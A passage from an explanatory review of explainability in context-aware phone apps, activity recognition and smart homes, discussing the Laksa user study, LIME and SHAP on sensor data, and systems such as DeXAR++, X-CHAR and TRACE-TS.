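| Place, such as office or library | Position estimated from Wi-Fi, GPS and phone masts | Comparison with places the owner had named |
| Motion, such as sitting or cycling | Accelerometer features, such as the phone's angle | Decision tree |
| Sound: talking, music or ambient noise | Microphone features, such as spectral entropy | Naive Bayes classifier |
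| Ringer | Phone setting | Read directly |
| Schedule: personal, work or nothing | Calendar | Read directly |
| Contactor: family, friend or coworker | The person asking | Category lookup |

Rules then combined the six contexts into a status. One rule marked the owner as unavailable if she was in her office and the phone picked up talking. The user study used six rules, and the owner was marked as available whenever none applied.

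The three inferred contexts needed different explanations. For place, a map showed one circle around the phone's estimated position and another around the named place. Laksa inferred "office" if the circles overlapped. For motion, a diagram showed the phone at the angles and levels of movement that the decision tree used as thresholds.

The sound classifier compared how often each feature value occurs with each type of sound. Write $x_i$ for the features of a recording. The odds of talking against music are then

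$$\frac{P(\text{talking}\mid x)}{P(\text{music}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{talking})}{P(\text{music})}\prod_i \frac{P(x_i\mid \text{talking})}{P(x_i\mid \text{music})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds that a sound is talking rather than music, based only on how common each is. Each feature of the sound then multiplies those odds. If long pauses are three times as common in talking as in music, detecting them triples the odds of talking. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a chart can show each feature as a bar whose length is the feature's weight and whose direction shows whether it favours talking or music. Laksa used such a chart to answer Why and Why Not questions about sound.

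In one scenario from the study, the phone's owner is squatting to reach a book in a library when a coworker's call rings loudly. She wants to know why the coworker didn't see her as unavailable.

| Layer | What the owner finds |
|---|---|
| Status | Available |
| Contexts | Place: office. Motion: standing (67%) or cycling (33%) |
| Map | The circle for her position overlaps the office and misses the library |
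| Location data | Latitude and longitude, distance error, number of Wi-Fi access points |

She can spot the mistake in the second row because she knows where she is. She can see how it happened from the map and the location data.

### Where a What If question makes sense

Lim and Dey included a type of explanation for a context only if users could use it to improve Laksa or to change their own behaviour. This is why they offered What If questions only for availability. Write $R$ for the rules:

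$$\text{availability} = R(\text{place}, \text{motion}, \text{sound}, \text{ringer}, \text{schedule}, \text{contactor})$$

A What If question changes only the inputs to $R$, without involving the sensors or classifiers. These inputs have values such as "office" or "silent", and anyone can think of sensible alternatives to them.

One layer down, the user would have to change something like spectral entropy, for which the usual formula is

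$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the sound's energy in frequency band $k$. With four bands, a whistle that puts all its energy into one band has an entropy of 0, and a hiss spread evenly over all four has an entropy of 2. A sound split evenly between two bands has an entropy of 1 whichever two they are, so a low rumble and a high squeal can have the same value. Someone who moved an entropy slider to 1 would not know which sound they had asked about.

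Lim and Dey tried to make these features easier to recognise. They renamed spectral entropy "pitch pureness", put it on a scale from 0 to 100, and let users listen to the range of pitches the phone had heard. They left out some features they thought too technical, but the classifier still used them, so the evidence chart grouped them as "hidden features". In one of the paper's examples, these were among the strongest evidence for music, and users had no way to check them.

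Some of the six contexts are not actionable either, since users can't choose whether a relative or a coworker will call. Yet two participants asked What If about this, to confirm that their family could still reach them in an emergency. If the answer had been no, they could have changed a rule. A What If question can therefore be useful even when the user doesn't control the input, provided that they understand the input and can act on the answer in some other way.

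Users can also work around the missing What If questions about sound and motion. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who wanted to know how a phone application would behave in a new situation either asked What If or acted out the situation and then read the Why explanation. An owner can play music near the phone and see how Laksa interprets it, much as a real wearer of the exercise detector could run up a flight of stairs, but a coworker viewing the owner's status from another building can't do this.

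### Finding the fault in the library

Lim and Dey recruited 13 people, one of whom left after the training session. Only one of the remaining 12 had a background in computing. Sessions averaged about two and a half hours, and each person went through three to six of seven scenarios in real places, such as walking across the campus or riding an exercise bike in a gym. Participants thought aloud while using Laksa on a tablet, and an experimenter followed them.

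The researchers simulated the sensor data from earlier recordings, which let them decide when Laksa would make a mistake. They also supplied the six availability rules. In ordinary use, owners would probably write their own rules and need less help remembering them.

In the library scenario, one participant asked What If with the place set to "library" and the ringer set to "silent", and got "semi-available", the right status. The rules evidently worked when they had the right inputs, so she had reason to suspect that Laksa had sensed something wrongly. Programmers find faults in a similar way, by feeding known values into one part of a program to see whether the problem is there or in an earlier part.

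She changed the ringer as well as the place, setting it to "silent" because she thought she should have silenced it. This test alone therefore can't rule out that the ringer made the difference. She could have checked by asking one more question with the ringer left as it was.

Two other participants noticed the wrong location faster by reading the list of current inputs, which is enough for someone who knows where they are. The What If question also gives users a reason to leave the rules alone. Without it, an owner annoyed by the call might add a rule to fix a problem caused by the location estimate.

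The explanations also changed whom people blamed. At first, four participants were annoyed with Laksa, and two thought they had forgotten to silence the phone. Two of those four then decided the coworker should have seen where they were and not called. Once they saw the status the coworker had seen, all of them blamed Laksa.

They then learned that the error came from a poor location estimate and that the library and the office were close together. Three forgave Laksa because they saw that the task was hard and that they would have to change a setting to make the sensing more precise. Two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor positioning to be as accurate as GPS is outdoors. Lim and Dey call explanations a "double-edged sword" for this reason. The forgiving participants, however, also knew what to adjust.

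### Careless settings and misread answers

What If questions led to careless mistakes. A second participant in the library scenario tried to check the status but forgot to change the place from "office", so the new calculation repeated the error they were looking for. In another scenario, a participant set the place to a café, the motion to sitting and the contactor to friends, and expected to be available. The answer was "unavailable" because the schedule was still set to "work". The six-field form keeps the current value of every field the user doesn't change, and users can easily forget that those values also affect the answer. Marking the unchanged fields might have prevented both mistakes.

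Some people mistook the conditions in a How To answer for a description of the present. One asked when she would be semi-available, saw that the rule required her to be in the library, and concluded that Laksa had located her correctly. Another saw that a certain result required a friend to be talking and thought the friend was talking. A tick or a cross beside each condition would show whether it currently holds.

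Several participants compared the How To answers with the current inputs by hand, although Laksa's Why Not answers gave the single relevant condition. One complained that the Why Not answers contained too many negatives. After trying both methods a few times, one participant realised that Why Not gave similar information with less work. Participants in Lim's 2009 experiment did not have to learn which type of question to use, because each received only one type of explanation.

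Others focused on one factor and ignored the rest. One participant decided that a friend who was at the office must be unavailable, although the rule also required talking. He kept looking for evidence that he was right and needed the experimenter's help to find the actual fault.

A longer list of inputs wouldn't have helped him. In an earlier field study, *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed office workers for six weeks as they used a display that estimated whether their managers could be interrupted, and found that showing the sensed inputs may not be enough to speed up understanding.

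Laksa also gave people too much to read. Its explanations of availability listed up to nine reasons, but one participant suggested showing three or four. Most participants looked at no more than three features of a sound or movement. Another participant grew tired of asking about a friend and felt that she "started getting less information about what he was doing". The status "available" may be particularly hard to explain briefly because it applied only when every rule had failed, so a full explanation has to cover each rule.

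### A certainty of 93%

Many participants liked the certainty figure because it was a single number. In one scenario, a friend was in a meeting, but Laksa reported with 93% certainty that the friend was listening to music. One participant accepted this because the figure was above 90%, and was confused when Laksa turned out to be wrong. Another opened the evidence chart and saw that one feature, pitch fluctuation, pointed strongly to talking while all the others pointed to music, which made her doubt the conclusion. This is the study's strongest evidence for drilling down, although it comes from one person and one error.

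Accepting the 93% figure was understandable. If such figures are accurate, 7 in 100 conclusions with 93% certainty are wrong, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a wrong one. But a naive Bayes classifier often overstates its certainty because it multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

Suppose that talking and music start out equally likely, and that a feature's value is 3.6 times as common in music. The probability of music is then 3.6/4.6, or 78%. Now add a second feature that measures almost the same thing. The classifier multiplies the odds by 3.6 again, to about 13 to 1, and the probability rises to 93%, although the second feature adds almost no new information. These numbers are invented, but real sound features overlap in this way, and a user who sees only the final percentage can't tell that they do.

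The percentages also cover only the outputs that the model can give, so they add up to 100% even when the right answer isn't one of them. The participant who checked whether Laksa could recognise squatting found 67% for standing and 33% for cycling, and accepted this because "cycling is kind of like squatting".

Low certainty causes the opposite problem. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, summarize a second experiment that Lim and Dey published in 2011: showing high certainty can raise people's trust in an application, but showing low certainty lowers it even if the application behaved correctly. By Fok and Weld's standard, which does not judge reliance by its outcome, doubting an application that is only 55% sure can be reasonable even if it turns out to be right. But the result also means that developers who report certainty honestly can drive users away from an application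 that mostly works.

Wang and colleagues tested two ways of dealing with uncertain inputs. Both start from an explanation that approximates the model near one case by a weighted sum, so that input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output. If the measurement could be off by $\epsilon_i$, the contribution could be off by $w_i \epsilon_i$. One version shows this spread. The other penalises weight on uncertain inputs, which shifts some of their influence to more certain ones. In a wine-quality example, an uncertainty of one percentage point in the alcohol content cut alcohol's contribution from +2.5 to +1.3.

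Showing the spread helped people understand the system but took more time and did not improve their decisions. Shifting the weight away from uncertain inputs improved trust, confidence and the quality of decisions. It would probably have been the wrong choice in the library, where the location was the uncertain input and playing it down would have led the owner away from the fault. Wang and colleagues' design still shows users which inputs are uncertain and lets them switch back to the original explanation. Which approach is better depends on whether someone wants to use the output or find out what is wrong with it.

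*Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) asked people to tell correct from incorrect outputs of a model that turns questions into database queries. People who spent longer on each example were generally more accurate, but those who saw only a confidence score were less accurate when they took longer. Participants chose how long to look, so uncertainty about the answer may explain both the longer times and the lower accuracy.

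### Less at first, more on demand

Lim and Dey proposed a redesign that offers only one to three questions at a time. The first screen would show just the conclusion and its certainty. Users could then ask Why, look at the inputs or see how certain the other possible outputs were. Someone who had expected a different output could ask Why Not, or compare How To with the current inputs. From the inputs, users could ask What If or go to the next layer down.

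Lim and Dey also suggested using the same simple picture to answer several questions, as the circles on the map already did. Participants called the circles "the bubble thing" and used them without worrying about which question they were asking. Sound and motion are harder to show this way because they depend on many different features. Lim and Dey also recommended worked examples of fault finding, because a shorter menu would not teach users how to search.

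They did not test the redesign, and they warn that explanations that are easier to use may not be the best for understanding. The redesign's first screen also displays the certainty figure prominently, and the participant who trusted the 93% stopped at that figure. A short warning that one feature conflicted strongly with the rest might have better encouraged users to look further.

Later studies suggest that many people never open the deeper layers. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) tracked 24 people using layered explanations of the hints in a tutoring program. Use varied widely and was lower for deeper pages. Only one person pressed a button to say they would have liked to know more. The others may have seen enough or stopped caring.

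Presentation makes a large difference to whether people use interactive options. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), 48% of the people offered such options used at least one. Among people whose explanation was a table, 56% used an option labelled "what was reported", compared with 4% of those whose explanation was text. Each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. People may miss an "on demand" layer if nothing on the first screen draws them to it.

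It may be better to show short explanations in full. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small devices. Eight participants said that always-on structured explanations were easy to access, while ones that adapted to the situation drew mixed reactions.

The order of an explanation's parts also matters. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), English-speaking participants answered 86% of comprehension questions correctly with the best ordering method and 70% with another, and the gap in French was similar. The median viewing time was about 40 seconds in every condition, so extra reading time is unlikely to explain the gap. But the second method did better than the first in one of the four situations tested, which counts against using a single sequence of questions for every purpose, as Lim and Dey's flow chart does.

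*Evaluating Intelligibility Usage and Usefulness in a Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2013) examines how much people would use such explanations outside a guided session. Wang and colleagues, reviewing Lim and Dey's research into how people used the different question types, note that people spent little time on explanations. Lim (2012) is more optimistic, concluding in the doctoral thesis *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* that people are willing to use well-designed explanations and that these can improve understanding and trust. These accounts can both be true if people look at explanations briefly and only when they have a reason.

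In *A Study of Deployed, Low-Cost Intelligent Interactive Systems*, 14 people kept a diary about everyday software for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. Interviews with 21 people suggested that users rarely wanted explanations because viewing one usually seemed to take more effort than it was likely to be worth. The Laksa participants, whom an experimenter had asked to investigate, also used explanations most when the application did something unexpected. A phone owner who wants an explanation once a month, such as after a call in a library, will have forgotten how the menus work by the next time.

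## Smart homes and wearables: explaining activity recognition today

Laksa's models of sound and motion used a list of named features, such as the phone's angle. Most current systems for human activity recognition instead use a neural network that learns its own features from the raw readings. This usually improves accuracy, but the user can then drill down only to those readings.

UCI-HAR, a standard dataset of such readings, comes from 30 volunteers who did six activities, such as walking upstairs and lying down, with a smartphone at the waist. The phone took 50 readings a second, which Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, divide into windows of 2.56 seconds. Each window shares half its readings with the one before. A three-axis accelerometer therefore gives the network 128 readings on each axis, or 384 numbers per window. The network turns these into a probability for each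 activity, and the device reports the most probable one.

The best model that Rastogi and colleagues compared recognised 97.5% of the UCI-HAR windows. On CAPTURE-24, which people recorded with wrist sensors during their daily lives, the best model recognised only 64%. People who wear such devices outside a laboratory will probably have many mistakes to ask about.

### Signals that no body produces

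One number from a window, such as a sideways reading of 0.12 g (12% of the acceleration due to gravity), means almost nothing without the other 383. The numbers also constrain each other. An accelerometer measures gravity as well as movement, and Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, combine its three axes into a total:

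$$r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

When a phone lies still, it measures only gravity, so $r$ is 1 g at any angle.

| Phone | x | y | z | Total r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying flat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted by 30 degrees | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Lying flat, with x raised by a slider | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |

In the last row, a user has changed only x, but a real tilt would also have lowered z. A flat phone that gave these readings for a whole window would have to accelerate sideways from a standstill to about 45 km/h in that time.

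The network returns an activity for this input too, but its training included nothing similar, so the answer is little evidence of how it treats a real wearer's movements. Kuschel and colleagues give an extreme example, a heart-rate signal in which a program has replaced every value with zero. The output may change only because no such signal occurred in training. Laksa's limit on What If questions makes even more sense with 384 raw inputs.

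### Importance scores on correlated signals

Software can alter the readings instead of the user, which is how LIME scores importance. It makes many altered copies of a window, for example by blanking out parts of it, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum $g$ to those outputs:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

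Here $f$ is the network and $z$ is an altered copy of the window $x$. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies closer to the original count more, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises sums with many terms. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. If the altered copies are signals that no human body produces, the weights partly describe how the network behaves on those signals.

Suppose two sensors on the same arm always give the same reading, so $x_1 = x_2$. One network computes $2x_1$, a second $2x_2$ and a third $x_1 + x_2$. All three give the same output for every real movement. But LIME alters the two readings separately, so it gives all the importance to the first sensor for the first network, all to the second sensor for the second, and half to each for the third. When a wearer is told that "the first sensor decided it", which sensor is named makes no difference to the output for any activity they could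 do.

Real sensors don't match this perfectly, but the problem occurs in practice. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, a review by Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the field's signals as noisy, strongly correlated and only indirectly related to the activities. It reports that Hussain and colleagues applied LIME to a recogniser that uses brain activity and found that correlations between channels affected the stability of the explanations. Bijalwan and colleagues' motion-sensor model averaged about 98.7% accuracy, yet LIME's explanations could vary from one example to the next. Saliency maps, which measure how steeply the output changes with each reading, don't need altered copies, but noise in the signal can make them unstable.

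Stable scores would still be of limited use, because they tell people where to look in the signal but not what they are looking at. What distinguishes running from walking is partly the rhythm of the steps, which belongs to the whole window and not to any reading in it. Kuschel and colleagues therefore split the signal into components that experts recognise, such as gravity and movement, and remove as many as they can without changing the output much. In essence, they solve

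$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigl|f(x_w) - f(x)\bigr| \le \delta$$

where $w_i$ is the share of component $i$ that remains (from 0 to 1), $x_w$ is the signal rebuilt from those shares, and $\delta$ is the largest change in output they allow. A baseline from the average of the training data stays in the signal, so the heart rate never falls to zero. This makes the altered signals more realistic but doesn't guarantee that a body could produce them. The program could remove a runner's movement, for example, and leave the racing heart.

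### The same gap in pictures of birds

Photographs have a milder version of this problem. People struggle to connect highlighted pixels with objects and ideas, which *Interactivity x Explainability*, the 2025 study of image explanations, calls the semantic-pixel gap. The study's 24 participants used mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. In one version, they could move the pointer over a highlighted area to see the name of the nearest part of the bird. They found it significantly easier to connect pixels with meaning in this version than in the static, filtering or editing versions, and they preferred it to the static and editing versions.

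The editing version let people change the bird through six menus, one for each part, so they could turn a red wing blue without editing pixels. Each menu had two options, which made 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, participants tried one edit at a time and undid it before the next. Even so, 11 people struggled to work out what caused what, because the inputs depended on each other.

The menus offered the bird's real attribute and a randomly chosen alternative, so some of the 64 birds may not have matched any species. A person can see that a bird looks odd, but few people could tell from three wavy accelerometer lines that a movement is impossible. It would help if users could point at part of the signal and read "left foot lands", but a program must first recognise the footstep, and it could be wrong.

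### Naming events in the home

Readings from home sensors are easier to describe than readings from a wrist sensor. A contact sensor on a fridge door, for example, shows only whether the door is open or closed. Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, used such sensors to explain to a remote caregiver what an older adult living alone was doing. An explanation method picks out the sensor events that most influenced the activity label and returns them as codes, such as M026. A template then turns the codes into a sentence.

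Of the four versions that Das and colleagues built, the one using SHAP did best, with accurate explanations 92% of the time. People preferred a sentence to a label alone, such as "sleeping", in 84% of the sampled scenarios. Some explanation methods raised people's confidence in the recogniser and others lowered it. These results are good evidence that people want more than a label, but not that a caregiver given a sentence would notice when the label is wrong. The user study also controlled for the explanations' truthfulness, so it provides little evidence of how people would react to the inaccurate 8%.

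Short windows also produce too many explanations. If a recogniser labels activity every 30 seconds, someone who spends 90 minutes making lasagne gets 180 labels, each with its own explanation. In *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers*, Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues address this with DeXAR++, which extends their earlier system, DeXAR. Both systems turn sensor data into states with plain names, such as "fridge door open", and draw them as a picture with a row for each state and a column for each second. An image classifier labels each 16-second picture, and an explanation method marks the squares that influenced the label.

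DeXAR explains each window separately. DeXAR++ joins consecutive windows with the same label, lines up their pictures and keeps the highest importance score for each state at each second if it exceeds a threshold. The reader gets one sentence and one simplified timeline for the whole activity.

Arrotta and colleagues recruited about 600 people online to grade the explanations but could use answers from only 121, because the others failed attention checks. The raters most liked explanations based on prototypes, which are typical examples that the classifier learns for each activity, and least liked those from Grad-CAM. DeXAR++ seemed to get better grades than DeXAR, but different people rated the two systems, so the comparison is uncertain.

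The raters saw only activities that the system had recognised correctly. A second test, which included mistakes, scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well it matched common sense. For instance, a television that is on counts in favour of "watching TV" but against "preparing a cold meal".

| Explanation method in DeXAR++ | Score when the label was right | Score when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
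| Prototypes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Arrotta and colleagues take the lower scores for wrong labels as a sign that the measure works. For a caregiver, though, how far the score drops matters more than how high it is. Prototypes gave explanations that sounded almost as sensible for wrong labels as for right ones, so a caregiver could rarely spot a mistake by noticing an odd explanation. LIME's explanations might be better for catching errors, although people liked them less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prototype method needs its own classifier. Arrotta and colleagues leave overreliance to future work.

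### Sub-activities and written reasoning

Unlike a sensor on a fridge door, a wrist sensor doesn't record events that already have names, so the network has to produce the names itself. *X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that first turns the signal into a sequence of sub-activities and then infers the overall activity from that sequence. For example, "enter, use toilet, flush, wash hands, exit" is a hygienic restroom visit, and the same sequence without the hand washing is an unhygienic one.

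To train the network, people only have to say what happened and in what order, not when each step began. The training method adds up the probabilities of every timing that gives the same sequence. Suppose the network gives "washing hands" a probability of 0.6 and "nothing relevant" 0.4 in each of two moments. The probability of washing is 0.24 for the first moment only, 0.24 for the second only, and 0.36 for both. All three count as washing hands once, so the total is 0.84.

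X-CHAR finds counterfactuals without altering the signal, by searching the training examples for the most similar sequence that led to a different overall label. It measures similarity by counting the steps it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap with a neighbour. For the unhygienic visit, the nearest example might be the same visit with hand-washing, which is one insertion away.

In online surveys with 75 people, Jeyakumar and colleagues showed two explanations at a time and asked which was better and easier to understand. People chose X-CHAR's explanations over ones that highlighted the raw signal or showed similar signals 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, and over other explanations made of sub-activities 76% to 85% of the time. The surveys measured preference, but an explanation that is easy to read can still be wrong. On a dataset of people doing morning activities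 in a kitchen, X-CHAR identified only 67% of the sub-activities correctly. It did much better on the other two datasets, but the researchers had made those by joining short recordings in set orders, so nobody had performed the full sequences.

Rastogi and colleagues built TRACE-TS, a system that writes out its reasoning. An observation such as "periodic arm acceleration" supports an inference such as "rhythmic arm swings", and several inferences support the conclusion "walking upstairs". Each observation comes with a sensor and a time interval that a reader can look up.

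During training, a separate recogniser and two importance methods mark the parts of each window of sensor data that mattered. A large language model turns these parts into a chain of reasoning, and a smaller one learns to produce such chains directly from sensor data. In use, the smaller model works alone and nothing calculates importance. When its explanation links an observation to part of the signal, that link is therefore generated text and doesn't prove that the model relied on that part.

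TRACE-TS averaged 84.4% accuracy across seven datasets, the highest in the comparison. When Rastogi and colleagues trained a version without the importance scores, accuracy fell only to 80.7%, but its score for matching the reference observations fell from 21% to zero. A recogniser can therefore be nearly as accurate while giving much worse reasons. Even 21% is low, though different observations can sometimes support the same conclusion. The full system's reasoning averaged 4.35 out of 5 for logic and 4.15 for being supported by the signal, but the raters were five experts, not wearers trying to understand a mistake.

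Here too, language models can add reasons that don't come from the classifier. In the master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) used a language model to describe the importance scores of a classifier trained on UCI-HAR. The model invented details based on general knowledge of sensors until Pourghasem gave it more detailed instructions. People in the user study preferred its texts to fixed templates, and most found text with a chart the most helpful.

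In the studies of all these systems, people read, compared or graded explanations but could not change anything. Some of the explanations would still suggest an action. A resident who learns that an open fridge led to the label "cooking" can open the fridge again and see what happens, and a nurse can wash their hands at the right moment. Rhythmic arm swings are also easy to repeat, but people can't act on a bright patch on an acceleration trace. X-CHAR's second stage works from the sub-activities, so it could probably go further and let people correct a missed step, much as people in the sparrow experiment corrected the concepts behind a prediction.

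### Rules that residents can change

Residents often want to know why their smart home did something, and the answer may be a simple rule. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, developed counterfactual explanations for homes and offices that run on such rules. A rule applies when all its conditions hold, and if several rules conflict, the one with the highest priority takes effect. The software looks for changes that would have produced the result the user expected, either by making a suitable rule apply or by stopping a conflicting rule from applying.

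The software generally discards changes that nobody can make, such as different weather, and any answer that needs more than three changes. It ranks the remaining answers higher if they involve fewer changes and fewer side effects, and also considers how recent and how unusual the events were. This is a version of the actionable set from the loan example, but here the software can often infer which changes are actionable from the type of condition.

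In the paper's example, Alice enters her living room in the evening and wants it dark, but the lamp is on. Four rules control the lamp.

| Condition | Lamp | Priority number |
|---|---|---|
| It is after 5 p.m. | On | 4 |
| The sun has set | On | 2 |
| It is sunny | Off | 1 |
| The room is empty | Off | 3 |

According to the software, the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This seems wrong under the paper's rules. The lamp would stay on either way, because the 5 p.m. rule overrides the empty-room rule if higher numbers take priority, and the sunset rule overrides it if lower numbers do. Even if the answer were right, it would be useless to Alice, who could leave the room but wants to be in it. She would do better to edit the two rules that turn the lamp on.

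Trapp and colleagues showed 17 of their personal contacts six confusing scenes on slides. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. In one scene, the lights were at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

People had no overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation. They rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53), though the second difference is too small to mean much with 17 people. They favoured causal explanations in the first two scenes and counterfactuals in the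 rest. If everyone saw the scenes in the same order, some of this change may have come from people getting used to the counterfactuals' clumsier wording.

Trapp and colleagues also report a significantly stronger preference for counterfactuals that people could act on, but the paper seems to mix up two of its scenes. It says that the second scene offers a practical change and the fifth offers none. Yet the explanation for the second scene is that a door would be open if it were not before 8:30 a.m., which nobody can change, while the fifth involves opening a door and a window. If the analysis used the same labels, the result is unreliable.

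The rules are still much easier to act on than a signal. Each has a few conditions in everyday words, and a resident can often change one condition without making the others impossible. The explanation can also quote the rule that controls the lamp instead of approximating a network. But many homes combine rules with activity recognition. Das and colleagues imagine a house that turns off the lights while someone is watching television because it has wrongly classified them as asleep. The rule "if asleep, lights off" is easy to understand, but the mistake came from the recogniser.

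### What a wearer or resident can still do

As with the exercise detector, a wearer can test a recogniser by moving. Ten seconds of walking gives six full windows at the UCI-HAR settings. Someone could walk with the phone in their hand, then in their pocket, and compare the labels. Repeating each walk a few times would help, because walks vary and a single changed label could be chance. This kind of test doesn't suit the epileptic seizure detectors that Kuschel and colleagues study, because wearers should not have to act out a seizure.

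People can also correct the label, since they usually know what they were doing, though they are less likely to know exactly when they started. Jeyakumar and colleagues point out that even public datasets contain errors in start and end times, which is one reason they train X-CHAR on the order of steps alone. A correction such as "I flushed, washed my hands and left" could therefore be enough to train a system like theirs, if its makers let users send corrections and retrained the model on them.

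Moving a sensor sometimes improves recognition. Kundu and colleagues describe how Benos and colleagues used SHAP on an activity recogniser for people who work alongside farm robots. Magnetometers on the torso were particularly important, which helped the researchers decide where to put sensors. But they were developing the system and could retrain it. A wearer who moves a phone from waist to pocket may make the labels less accurate, because many recognisers work well only with the device arrangement they were trained on. A resident whose motion detector covers both the kitchen and the hall could more safely turn it to cover only one.

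Changing the rule may be the easiest option, because it can prevent the harm without fixing the recogniser. The person watching television could change "if asleep, lights off" to "if asleep and the television is off, lights off". The recogniser would still mistake watching television for sleep, but the lights would stay on. They would also stay on all night if the person fell asleep with the television on.
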